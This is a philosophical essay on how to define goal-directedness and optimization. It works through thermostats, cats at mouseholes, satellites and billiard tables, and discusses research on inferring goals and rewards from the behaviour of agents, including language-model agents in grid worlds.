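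This test would include some systems that have no target set, but it doesn't cover the agent that wants to go faster. If its rocket gains speed at a constant rate and something slows it by 100 metres per second, the rocket will keep getting faster but remain 100 metres per second slower than it would have been. To count the agent as optimizing, we need some ordering of speeds, or an equivalent endless series of targets such as "faster than 1,000 metres per second" and "faster than 2,000".

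The reader who proposed a utility function also pointed out that Flint's essay doesn't define what it means to evolve toward a target set. If a system has to reach the set, one that always falls short doesn't qualify. If it only has to get closer, we need a measure of distance. That measure would already rank all the configurations, and the reader doubted that there was much point in also designating some of them as the target set.

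### A dial set to 20 degrees

An ordering of states can give the rocket a direction, but we can't use it to show that Ehring's bird is trying to kill. To address failures like this, the philosophers F. R. Adams (1979) and R. J. Faber (1986) proposed that a goal-directed system contains a representation of its goal. Tugby explains that on Adams's view, feedback signals come from this representation rather than from the target itself, so the target need not exist. In a thermostat, the dial's position might represent the goal.

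Suppose the house that loses 100 watts per degree has its dial at 20 degrees, but it is −5 outside and the heater can supply at most 1,000 watts. With the heater on all the time, the room stays at 5 degrees and returns to 5 after someone briefly opens a window. In this weather, Flint's definition gives the system a target of 5 degrees, while Adams can say that its goal is 20. Adams's approach also works for the program that looks for an impossible fraction, since the condition it checks for is written in its code. Tugby's own alternative treats goal-directedness as an irreducible power directed at a result that may never occur, but Tugby admits that it isn't clear whether this can accommodate impossible goals.

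The drawback is that we then have to explain what makes something a representation. Tugby notes that people being able to read the dial can't be enough, because the cyberneticians regarded having a goal as a property of the machine itself. But it seems implausible that a thermostat literally represents anything to itself. And if representing something that doesn't exist requires the kind of aboutness that thoughts have, the theory may rely on a notion that already involves purpose.

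The thermostat with the bad sensor, which holds the room at 26, shows how hard this is to avoid. The representation theory is attractive because it seems to let us say that the goal is 20 and the thermostat is failing. But if someone rubs the numbers off the dial, the thermostat works exactly as before, and the only temperature its behaviour connects with this position of the dial is 26. We can then say that the position represents 20 only by appealing to the thermostat's designers or to what its sensor was supposed to do.

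## The same cat and a bowl of cream

The faulty thermostat's behaviour fits both a goal of 20 degrees, which it misses, and a goal of 26, which it reaches. Scheffler called this kind of problem the difficulty of multiple goals. It also arises for the claim that the cat at the mousehole would chase a mouse if one came out. Tugby quotes Scheffler's reply that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared within its range. Both statements are true of the cat, but nobody thinks it is sitting at the hole because it wants cream.

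The cat's behaviour fits too many goals. Ehring's bird of prey means to kill but regularly only wounds, so its behaviour closely fits a goal it doesn't have. We could try to expose the mistake by giving the bird an already wounded animal. If it wants to kill, it should strike again, and if it wants only to wound, it has nothing left to do. But a bird too tired to strike twice would leave the animal alone in either case.

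### Two mouseholes

Sommerhoff's directive correlation handles the case of the cream better than a simple statement about what the cat would do. Suppose there are two mouseholes, and the cat sits at the one that smells of mice. Where the mice have nested affects both where the cat sits and where a mouse will come out. If the cat sat at the other hole, the mouse would get away. So the cat's position is directively correlated with its surroundings with respect to catching a mouse.

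A bowl of cream doesn't run away, so the cat can get to it from either hole. Sommerhoff's definition requires that the cat miss the goal when its position doesn't match the nest's, but the cat can get the cream whether or not they match. The two positions are therefore not directively correlated with respect to getting cream. Directive correlation can't distinguish hunting a mouse from hunting a vole that uses the same hole, but it excludes cream, Scheffler's rival goal. As in earlier cases, it requires a boundary between the cat and its surroundings.

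Flint's definition has no such boundary. If the configuration space includes rooms with a mouse and rooms with cream, the cat ends up with the mouse from some configurations and with the cream from others. We can describe this as two target sets with separate basins, or as one target set in which the cat has eaten. Scheffler's objection carries over in this respect, because we can correctly predict what the cat would do from either description but can't tell from either what it is doing at the hole.

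### 511 targets for one end state

Flint's definition allows many targets even when only one outcome is possible. Suppose a basin has ten states, and all of them lead to one end state, where the system stays. The system then ends up in every subset of the basin that contains the end state. Each of the other nine states can be in such a subset or not, so there are 2⁹ = 512 such subsets. All of them except the whole basin are smaller than the basin, so 511 qualify as target sets.

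We could also require that the system never leave the target set after entering it. Suppose the ten states form a chain, in which the tenth leads to the ninth and so on down to the first. A set that contains the fifth state must then also contain the first four, and only nine of the 511 sets meet the requirement. But if every state other than the end state leads directly to it, the requirement doesn't exclude any of the 511.

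A better repair defines the target as the smallest set that the system reaches from everywhere in the basin and then never leaves. A system with finitely many states and fixed rules always has exactly one such set, which contains its end states and any states it keeps cycling through. This set also gets the highest score on log₂(basin ÷ target). In a basin of ten states, the end state alone scores 3.3 bits, while a set of nine states scores 0.15. The repair can fail if there are infinitely many states, as with the guess that moves right forever.

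But the smallest set is often too specific. Suppose the only paint in the building crew's chamber is blue. The crew always ends up with a blue house and sawdust on the floor, so the smallest set contains only blue houses with sawdust, even if the blueprint mentions neither. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises the general problem of how to distinguish a system directed toward a goal, such as winning a tennis match, from one directed toward the same goal with an extra detail, such as winning by a certain margin.

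Perturbing the system is a good way to separate goals from by-products. If someone replaces the blue paint with red and the crew builds a red house, the smallest set for the enlarged basin also includes red houses. A crew told to build a blue house would have left the red paint alone. If someone sweeps up the sawdust and the crew doesn't scatter more, the set also includes clean floors. However, somebody has to think of each detail and find a way to vary it.

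### The lowest point and a pencil mark

A marble at rest in a bowl is at the lowest point, where its potential energy is least. If someone has drawn a pencil mark there, the marble is also touching the mark. Under Flint's definition, these are three descriptions of one target, because a target set is the same set of states however we describe it. Goals seem to be different, since someone can want to touch a mark without caring whether it is at the lowest point.

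Perturbations can distinguish these descriptions. Suppose the bowl has 1,024 cells, and the marble and the mark can each be in any of them, which makes 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 configurations. The marble is in the lowest cell in 1,024 of these and at the mark in 1,024, and one configuration belongs to both sets. From every starting point, the marble ends up in the lowest cell, but it ends up at the mark only if the mark is there. If the marble is steel, a magnet under one side of the bowl distinguishes the other two descriptions, because the marble then settles a little way up that side, where its total potential energy is least, instead of in the lowest cell.

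*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* gives the example of a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. We could use a yellow block to test which of the two it is searching for. We couldn't use a similar test on another of the paper's examples, an astronaut on the way to the Evening Star, because the Evening Star and Venus are the same planet. The square-root program is similar, since the positive number that minimizes (x² − 2)² is always the positive number whose square is two.

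A critic of the system-property theory could say that behaviour still doesn't determine the astronaut's goal. This matters less for Flint's definition, because both descriptions of the goal predict the same destination under every perturbation. The objection from different descriptions therefore carries over only when the descriptions can differ in their predictions and nobody has tested them.

### An ordering for every system

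Flint also worried that replacing target sets with an ordering of states might make every system an optimizing system, since we can always come up with some preference ordering that explains what a system does.

A reader doubted this and imagined a universe that contains only a box with a rock in it. Nothing happens, and if someone moves the rock out of the box, nothing else happens. We could say the system optimizes an ordering in which all states are equal, but the reader proposed excluding that ordering, just as we would exclude a target set that contains every state. Flint agreed and added that the degree of optimization here is zero because the target set is as large as the basin.

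The rock does show a limit to Flint's worry. If every step has to lead to a higher-ranked state, no ordering fits a rock that stays where it is or a clock hand that returns to twelve, because a state would have to rank above itself. But any system that never repeats a state fits some ordering. For example, a burning candle keeps moving up an ordering that ranks shorter candles higher, even after someone cuts a piece off. If we include the elapsed time in the state, no system ever repeats a state, so the rock and the clock fit an ordering too.

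*Defining optimization* lists a similar problem, trivial optimization targets. Whatever a system does, one could argue that it was optimizing for exactly that outcome, just as one can find a utility function to fit any sequence of choices. Dovetail doesn't consider this a serious challenge, but thinks a good definition has to clarify it. The problem does seem minor for target sets, because an outcome that the system reaches from only one starting point has almost no basin. Orderings don't exclude trivial targets in this way, so they need a further condition.

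Flint considered measuring how tightly an ordering constrains a system. An ordering by entropy fits every closed physical system, but it is almost flat, so it should count for little, as should the universe's approach to thermal equilibrium. Flint expected a suitable measure to exist but didn't have one. Flint also considered requiring the ordering to have a short description, or a shorter one than competing explanations, and thought this might work but was wary of it.

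### What a description costs

We can first apply the simplicity requirement to target sets. A marble that always comes to rest in the same one of 1,024 cells scores 10 bits. Identifying that cell by its number in a list also takes 10 bits, so there is no net gain. "The lowest cell" may take fewer bits, which would leave a gain. There are 2¹⁰²³ sets that contain the resting cell, so picking out an arbitrary one takes 1,023 bits, and no set scores more than 10. The requirement therefore excludes almost all the nested targets, but it doesn't help with the cat, since a mouse is about as easy to describe as a bowl of cream.

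Simplicity works even less well if the system may be bad at pursuing its goal. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what an agent is rewarded for from its behaviour. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and accounts for all the agent's mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, so any pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π fits the observations.

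Every possible reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce π anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs:

- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for what the agent in fact does and 0 for anything else;
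- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function reversed.

A short program can construct each of these pairs from the behaviour, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of any pair gives another pair of about the same complexity. For example, a cat that wants mice and hunts well behaves exactly like a cat that wants to avoid mice and plans as badly as it can.

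Ehring's bird is an example. A bird that wants to kill but aims slightly badly makes the same dives as one that wants to wound and aims perfectly. A preference for simpler explanations would, if anything, favour the second, since it doesn't include an error. Armstrong and Mindermann add that observing the agent in more environments won't necessarily show which explanation is right. An AI system that acted on the reward function it inferred couldn't rule out a loss of at least half the worst possible loss.

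Their result depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, which has no agreed definition. In a contrived language, the correct pair could have the shortest description. They also give only a qualitative argument that the pair people would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones. One reason they give is that the accepted pair would have to specify human biases precisely, including how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. Still, the reversed pair shows that simplicity alone can't identify the goal.

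Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need normative assumptions about likely rewards or rational planning, and that observation can't supply them. People presumably share such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want. A system-property theorist can't easily use this solution, because it relies on judgements about goals that the theory was supposed to explain.

Later methods still depend on assumptions of this sort. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) infers an agent's goal from the first part of its path, which usually fits several goals. It assumes the goal belongs to a predefined set and the agent takes close to the shortest route. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the rewards behind a language model's training and acknowledges that several reward functions can produce the same behaviour. *Learning from Failures* (2025) says that infinitely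 many reward functions fit, and tries to narrow the range by using failures as evidence.

### Scoring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask the slightly different question of how far we can see a system as pursuing a goal at all. Following Dennett, they call a system goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it optimizes that function. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness.

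To calculate it for a known utility function, they consider every average utility that an agent could achieve, from the worst to the best. For each one, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. They then pick whichever of these models best predicts what the system does, and compare it with random guessing. For a single decision with n options, the score is

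goal-directedness = average of log P(action) − log(1/n)

where P(action) is the probability that the best model gives to the action the system takes. For a series of decisions, they add up the scores.

Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best model also gives an 80% chance of going toward the cheese, so the average log probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69. In bits, the scores are 0.28 and 1.

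A marble gets the same score as the second mouse. If we release it to the left or right of the lowest point and treat the direction it rolls as its decision, it always goes toward the bottom. The utility function "be at the bottom" predicts this perfectly, so the marble scores 0.69. The equilibrium problem therefore carries over to this measure, unless we have another reason not to treat the marble's direction as a decision.

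The measure also doesn't distinguish a goal from its reverse. A mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 too. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score indicates how unlikely the behaviour is to be accidental, and they note that one could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

If MacDermott and colleagues don't know the utility function, they take the highest score over a class of candidates. For the mouse, the candidates can be all functions of whether it gets the cheese, of which only three matter: preferring cheese, preferring no cheese, and being indifferent. If the candidates can also reward the system's own actions, some function rewards exactly what the system does, as in the second of Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs. Any system that acts without randomness then gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues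 avoid this by using functions of other variables, such as position, but the score then depends on which variables they choose. They mention penalizing complex functions as an alternative.

They tested the measure in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, in which an agent travels from the top left corner to the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top edge. The agent gets +10 in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere, and wind sometimes blows it an extra square up. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored the best possible behaviour for each version. When the utility function was unknown, they trained a small neural network to find the best candidate.

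| Goal squares | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a larger goal, the score for the actual reward falls by about half, because more kinds of behaviour do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. The score for the best function stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the actual reward does. In the first row, the actual reward scored higher than the best function the search found, so the search evidently missed a better one.

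In another experiment, the agent made some of its moves at random. With 10% random moves, the actual reward scored 2.4 and the best function found scored 26.1. At 50% the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were below 0.1. Random behaviour therefore scores close to zero, as it should, but with 10% random moves, a goal other than the one the researchers set scores more than ten times as high as theirs.

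The results for larger goals resemble the case of the blue house, in which the smallest target set was too specific. We could block the nearest squares to see whether the agent would go to the others. However, the measure only covers conditions in which somebody has observed the system. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that scoring behaviour under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

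They also prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome. A cat that can eat a mouse only by catching it is at least as directed toward catching as toward eating. This helps researchers detect goals without waiting for the final outcome, but it also means they can't use the measure to tell whether the cat ultimately wants to catch the mouse or eat it.

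### A key that opens nothing

We are confident about the cat partly because we know a lot about cats. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what an animal wants in most situations. Language models are much harder, according to the paper, because there is no such list for them and their beliefs are often uncertain too.

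One response is to design experiments in which rival goals lead to different behaviour. Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, explain that this result requires an agent that maximizes utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and an observer who sees everything and can design those environments. They doubt that these assumptions hold for agents built from language models. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume only that a model of the world guides the agent. They derive bounds on what the agent will do in new environments, which limit how well anyone can predict its actions from behaviour alone.

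Arghal and colleagues asked OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B to navigate to a goal square in a grid. Its performance didn't change significantly when they rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. This counts against rival explanations such as a preference for moving right.

In another grid, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. This behaviour fits a goal of reaching the square, with the key as a means, but it also fits having the key as a goal in itself. When the door was removed, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the model picked it up in 67% of runs.

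The test separated the two goals, but the model's behaviour didn't fully fit either. It usually ignored the useless key, so it wasn't simply collecting keys, but the key still attracted it. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, it may be a mistake to ask which single goal the model had, much as it would be for a cat that glances at cream while waiting for a mouse.

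Ehring's bird example requires a different test, one that separates what a system wants from what it can do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures a language model's abilities on subtasks and then checks how fully the model uses them on a larger task. For the bird, we would first find out how accurately it can strike. If wounding is the best it can do, its record is compatible with trying to kill. But this method takes the goal as given, so it can't show that the bird wants to kill rather than wound.

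Arghal and colleagues also trained a second, smaller network to reconstruct a map of the grid from their model's internal activity. About 70% of the reconstructed squares were correct. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed map. Some wrong moves would match an inaccurate map by chance, so the true share of mistakes that come from a faulty map is probably lower. Even so, this kind of evidence could distinguish a bird with bad aim from one that wants to wound. It would be stronger if changing the map reliably changed the model's moves. In preliminary tests, they could change the moves only by altering all the model's layers at once, so they haven't yet established that the model uses the map to choose its moves.

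## A satellite, a billiard table and a liver

In the experiment where a language model had to fetch a key, the boundary between the model and the grid was clear because they were separate pieces of software. Most physical systems have no boundary drawn in advance, so whoever describes the system has to draw one and decide which influences belong to its normal running and which count as disturbances. If these decisions determine whether the system has a goal, the goal is partly a product of the description.

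### Where the object ends

Rosenblueth and colleagues start by separating an object from its surroundings, and almost everything else in their scheme depends on where the observer draws the boundary. In a room with a thermostat and a heater, the object could be the thermostat alone, with the room's temperature as its input and switching the heater as its output. If the object is instead the whole room, the temperature is internal and the weather is the input. They define a goal as a correlation between the object and something else. The thermostat can have such a correlation with the air around it, but one is harder to find for the whole room, because the heating is meant to stop the room's temperature from following the weather.

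Rosenblueth and colleagues make a related choice, admitting that each of their divisions arbitrarily singles out one feature that seemed interesting and that many other classifications are possible.

*Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) revives an objection by the philosopher Hans Jonas that makes the choice of boundary look like a serious fault. When a pilot steers a ship with the help of instruments and motors, we readily locate the purpose in the pilot. If an automatic steering mechanism replaces the pilot, the cybernetic account locates the purpose in the sensors, the motors and the connection between them as a whole. But the ship behaves the same way in both cases, so an account based on behaviour should treat the human pilot as just another component. Jonas adds that if the pilot merely follows orders, we have to look to the commander for the purpose that explains the voyage.

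Nahas concludes that the cyberneticians lacked a criterion for what kind of thing can have a goal. They could reply that the pilot, the steering mechanism and the whole ship all have goals, since their definition doesn't require a goal to have a single owner. This avoids the contradiction, but they still could not explain why we would ask the pilot rather than the rudder where the ship is going.

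Ashby accepted that when organism and environment are treated as a single system, the line between them becomes "partly conceptual, and to that extent arbitrary" (1960, quoted in Šekrst 2026, *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*). Ashby added that the division becomes vague if we ignore anatomy and consider only how the system functions. Ashby relied instead on essential variables, such as body temperature, which have to stay within certain limits. Šekrst argues that these limits give an organism norms of its own. We can use them to judge which outcomes matter, but only once we know which thing has to survive.

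In 1968 the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the physicist Heinz von Foerster launched second-order cybernetics, which applied the field's methods to cyberneticians themselves. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its main idea as that observers are not external to the systems they study. According to Nahas, the movement never produced an account of goals to replace the one from 1943.

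It did influence the theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela published in 1972. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that continually regenerates itself and thereby marks itself off from its surroundings. A living cell makes the membrane that encloses it, so no observer has to choose its boundary. But Maturana and Varela held that purpose and function belong to the observer's description and do not explain how the system works. Their criterion also excludes torpedoes and thermostats, which do not produce their own parts, so the system-property theory can't apply that criterion to the machines the theory was meant to cover.

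### Orbits and pockets

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint gives a satellite as an example of something that isn't an optimizing system, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a push. If a satellite is in a circular orbit 400 kilometres up, a forward push of 10 metres per second raises the far side of the orbit by about 35 kilometres, and with no air the far side stays at that height.

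The colleague who thought of the one-way bottle cap replied that the satellite is an optimizing system with a different target, burnt wreckage on the Earth's surface. Drag from the thin air at 400 kilometres eventually brings the satellite down from any nearby orbit. The push of 10 metres per second only changes when and where it lands. The basin does have an edge, since a forward push of about 3.2 kilometres per second would send the satellite away from the Earth for good.

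Many satellites carry thrusters that keep them in a chosen orbit. If we include the thrusters in the system, it is an optimizing system for that orbit, and drag is a disturbance that the thrusters correct. If we instead take the ground as the target, drag moves the satellite toward the target and the thrusters are the disturbance.

Flint's essay later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states into which a system settles, and counts the states in the loop as a target set. But an orbit without air or thrusters isn't a limit cycle in the usual sense, because neighbouring orbits don't approach it. The example is consistent with the essay's earlier remark about a satellite only if the second satellite has something like thrusters.

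Flint's other negative example is a billiard table with the balls in motion. If somebody moves a ball, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement, so Flint concludes that there is no target set. The colleague asked what would happen if the balls lost no energy to friction or collisions. They would keep bouncing until they fell into the pockets, apart from any that got into a repeating path. The colleague therefore proposed treating friction as a disturbance to a system that tends to put every ball in a pocket. On a real table, friction usually stops the balls before they reach a pocket. If it slows a ball by 0.1 metres per second every second, a ball that starts at 2 metres per second stops after 20 seconds and 20 metres, unless it falls into a pocket first.

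| What the description includes | Target | Disturbances | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and gravity | Original orbit | A push | No |
| Satellite, gravity and drag | Wreckage on the ground | A push or a thruster firing | Yes |
| Satellite, gravity and thrusters | Original orbit | A push or drag | Yes |
| Billiard table with friction | One arrangement of the balls | Somebody moves a ball | No |
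| Billiard table with friction | Every ball at rest | Somebody moves a ball | Yes |
| Billiard table without friction | Every ball in a pocket | Somebody moves a ball, or friction | Yes, apart from repeating paths |

Some of these differences arise only because the rows use different targets. A satellite can fail to return to its orbit and still reliably fall to the ground, so the first two rows don't contradict each other once both include drag. Similarly, in the fifth row, which isn't in the colleague's reply, moving a billiard ball changes where the balls stop but not whether they stop. Flint was therefore wrong to say that the billiard table has no target set, although "every ball at rest" is an uninteresting target, like the bottom of a bowl.

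The treatment of friction is a more serious problem. The colleague concluded that something can be an optimizing system even if disturbances always keep it from its target, since Flint's wording requires only a tendency. But friction acts for as long as a ball is moving. If a permanent influence can count as a disturbance, we can say that any system tends toward whatever it would reach if nothing prevented it. This has the same fault as Woodfield's attempt to say what the cat would do if nothing got in its way.

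We can avoid this by counting something as a disturbance only if it changes the system's state and then stops. Anything that keeps acting or keeps coming back belongs to the system and its laws. By this rule, the real billiard table tends toward rest, and only an imaginary table tends toward having all its balls in the pockets. If the satellite actually has working thrusters and flies through thin air, the thrusters and the air both belong to the system, which stays in orbit while the fuel lasts. Drag and thrusters no longer swap roles, because neither is a disturbance.

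### A liver and a bank balance

This rule fits Flint's general advice to study the complete physical system, not just a part of it that something else acts on. Flint applies the advice to Filan's question about the liver. If the liver of someone working to make money stopped functioning, the income would stop too. A definition that compares what happens with and without a thing therefore implies that the liver optimizes income, which Filan considered absurd.

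In *The ground of optimization*, Flint takes the system to be a person together with the whole human economy and the rest of the world. The basin of attraction contains the configurations that include a healthy person with a healthy liver and the goal of making money. The target set contains those in which the person's bank balance is high. The person can overcome a fair variety of obstacles, so the whole is an optimizing system. But Flint holds that the question of whether the liver is the part that does the optimizing has no answer in general, and proposes to "dissolve the concept of an optimizer".

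Flint compares this with asking whether the planet or the star is the engine of orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is its true engine of locomotion. The fuel pump is the better comparison because, like the liver, it is necessary for a result that many other parts also help to produce. But this doesn't imply that all parts are equal. A mechanic can explain what the pump does and how that differs from what the driver does. Flint allows for such differences in some systems, since the notion of duality lets us call a robot the engine and call the vase it carries the object.

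The classic theory gives the wrong answer about the liver. The liver stores sugar after a meal and releases it during a fast, which keeps blood sugar fairly steady. The time since the last meal affects both the liver's response and the supply of sugar from the gut. If everything else is normal, the person earns a steady income only if the response matches the supply. If the liver stored sugar during a fast, for example, the person would fall ill and stop earning. The liver's response is therefore directively correlated with its surroundings with respect to income. The liver is also plastic and persistent with respect to income, since it compensates for missed meals that would otherwise interrupt the person's work.

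So Filan's counterexample to a modern definition also works against Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Nagel. Under these definitions, any organ that an activity depends on inherits the goal of that activity. Flint avoids this by not assigning the goal to a part. But that means Flint also can't say that the liver regulates blood sugar, which is a good description of one of its functions.

### A saboteur in the chamber

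Flint's answer removes the line between an agent and its environment, but someone still has to choose where the whole system ends. For the building crew, it ends at the wall of a sealed chamber. For the person making money, it includes the world economy. The choice isn't completely free, since someone who leaves out the air will wrongly predict that the satellite stays up. Including too much does less harm, because adding a distant star to the description doesn't change the satellite's predicted path.

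We also have to choose T, the limit Flint suggested on how long the system runs. Suppose a satellite has fuel for ten years and would fall to the ground within two years after that. Its target is the orbit if T is five years and the ground if T is twenty, even though the satellite, the atmosphere and the laws of physics are the same in both cases. Flint's other suggestion, an external power source, again requires us to draw a boundary between the system and what supplies it.

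A closed system also has nothing outside it that could disturb it. Flint imagines dropping in at night to remove some of the building crew's walls, but in his example the visitor is not part of the system. Second-order cybernetics would include the visitor, which can change the result.

Suppose the house has four walls, the visitor removes two every night, and the crew can rebuild one a day. If the visitor comes for three nights and leaves, the number of walls falls from four to none, and the crew needs four days to restore the house. The visits were a disturbance, and the finished house is still the target. If the visitor lives in the chamber and never stops, the number of walls goes

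4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 0, 1, 0, 1

and then continues to alternate between none and one. The whole chamber no longer tends toward a finished house.

The rule about disturbances that stop describes both cases correctly. But anyone watching the second chamber would say that the crew is trying to build a house and the visitor is trying to prevent it. To say this, we have to draw a line inside the chamber between the crew and the visitor, and studying the closed whole was supposed to make such lines unnecessary. Flint's approach therefore handles the observer's choice well for predicting what will happen, but not for identifying who is working toward what.

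Even after fixing the edge, the observer still has to choose which disturbances to consider. We could ask what happens if somebody moves the bricks, injures a worker or rewrites the blueprint. Each disturbance that stops is equivalent to starting the system in another state, so choosing a list of such disturbances amounts to choosing a configuration space.

### Looking for agents by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tried to find by experiment which part of an optimizing system is the agent, a question they note Flint leaves open. They doubt that retargetability can help answer it, because intervening on almost any part of a system changes the outcome. They propose instead that an agent is anything that would adapt its behaviour if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it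 would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way with a probability of 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

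and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. Moving the cheese has the same effect. The mouse's choice therefore adapts to how its actions work, which identifies it as a decision.

A further test distinguishes ends from means. If the experimenters make the mouse's chance of getting cheese the same wherever it ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so its position was a means. The cheese is an end, because it has no further effect in this example that the experimenters could cut off, and the mouse adapts to where the cheese is as long as its movements affect its chance of getting it. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into algorithms and prove that, under certain assumptions,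 the algorithms identify every decision, what it aims at and which decisions belong to the same agent.

Although Kenton and colleagues don't discuss the liver, their test answers Filan's question. Suppose an employer starts paying someone more when their blood sugar is low. The person might skip breakfast, but their liver would keep releasing sugar as before. Only the person adapts to how income depends on blood sugar, so the person is the one pursuing the income. The test improves on both directive correlation and Flint's approach.

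An existing thermostat fails the test because it doesn't adapt if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, as in the earlier example of reversed controls. Kenton and colleagues accept that it isn't an agent by itself. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. By the same reasoning, they consider a process that trains a program by rewards to be an agent, but the trained program usually isn't one if it no longer learns.

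They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. The cyberneticians couldn't accept this repair, because they wanted goals to depend only on the system as it is now. It also extends the system's boundary into the past, and somebody has to decide how far. If we include the designers, the combination unsurprisingly adapts, since designers would adapt whatever they were building.

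Kenton and colleagues assume that decisions that bear on the same ultimate value belong to one agent. They show that when a human and a robot share exactly the same aim, the method correctly maps the influences among their decisions but assigns all the decisions to one agent. It could merge Jonas's pilot with an automatic steering mechanism in the same way if both had the same destination.

Someone also has to choose the variables before the algorithms can run. If the description of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the algorithms label the mouse's position as what the mouse values. MacDermott and colleagues further object that the experimenter has to sort the variables by hand into ordinary ones and ones that describe how the others work, and that the method gives only a yes-or-no answer. Kenton and colleagues themselves call a choice of variables a frame and say that what counts as a decision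 depends on it.

### Frames of reference

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes this its main point, arguing that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference. It defines an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. It argues that each of these four conditions requires a prior choice.

To illustrate the boundary, the paper borrows the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. We can count the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. There are more ways to draw the boundary of a learning program. It could include a whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the network's last few layers. The choice can change quantities such as the agent's best policy.

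The second condition raises the old question of how to distinguish active behaviour, such as a bird's wingbeats, from passive behaviour, such as the fall of a wall hit by a wrecking ball. Behaviour is active if the system is its source. Here the paper relies on Kenton and colleagues' result that whether we find an agent depends on which causal variables we include. The third condition faces the familiar problem of trivial goals, such as a rock's goal of rolling downhill.

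The fourth condition has a similar problem. A thermostat switches the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one, so its output adapts to its input. But it always follows the same rule, so it doesn't adapt if adapting means changing the rule. Kenton and colleagues require a change of rule, while the cyberneticians required only that the output respond to the input, which explains much of their disagreement about thermostats.

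These arguments aren't equally strong. Moving the boundary changes which object we are asking about. A person with a stick weighs more than the same person without it, but that doesn't make weight a matter of perspective. The paper acknowledges that readers may regard the boundary as a special case for this reason, and argues that the other three conditions also depend on a frame. For those, it shows that reasonable frames can give different answers about many systems, but it doesn't follow that all frames are equally good. The paper leaves open how to choose a frame, suggesting predictive or explanatory power as a possible standard, and doesn't yet offer a formal definition of a frame or a proof.

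Velocity is relative to a frame too, and this causes no trouble in physics. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 metres per second is moving at 31 metres per second relative to the ground. Both figures for the passenger's speed are correct, and we can convert one into the other by adding or subtracting the speed of the train. Observers in different frames also agree on whether two trains will collide. We don't yet have a general rule for converting claims about agency from one frame to another.

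Flint's definition allows a limited kind of conversion between descriptions. From a description that includes the satellite, the air and the thrusters, we can also predict what the satellite would do with the thrusters switched off, but we can't predict the thrusters' effect from a description that omits them. So if two people disagree because each has left out something different, they can combine their descriptions and work out the result for the larger system. Once they also agree on the target and the time T, they can disagree only about the facts and the range of starting states.

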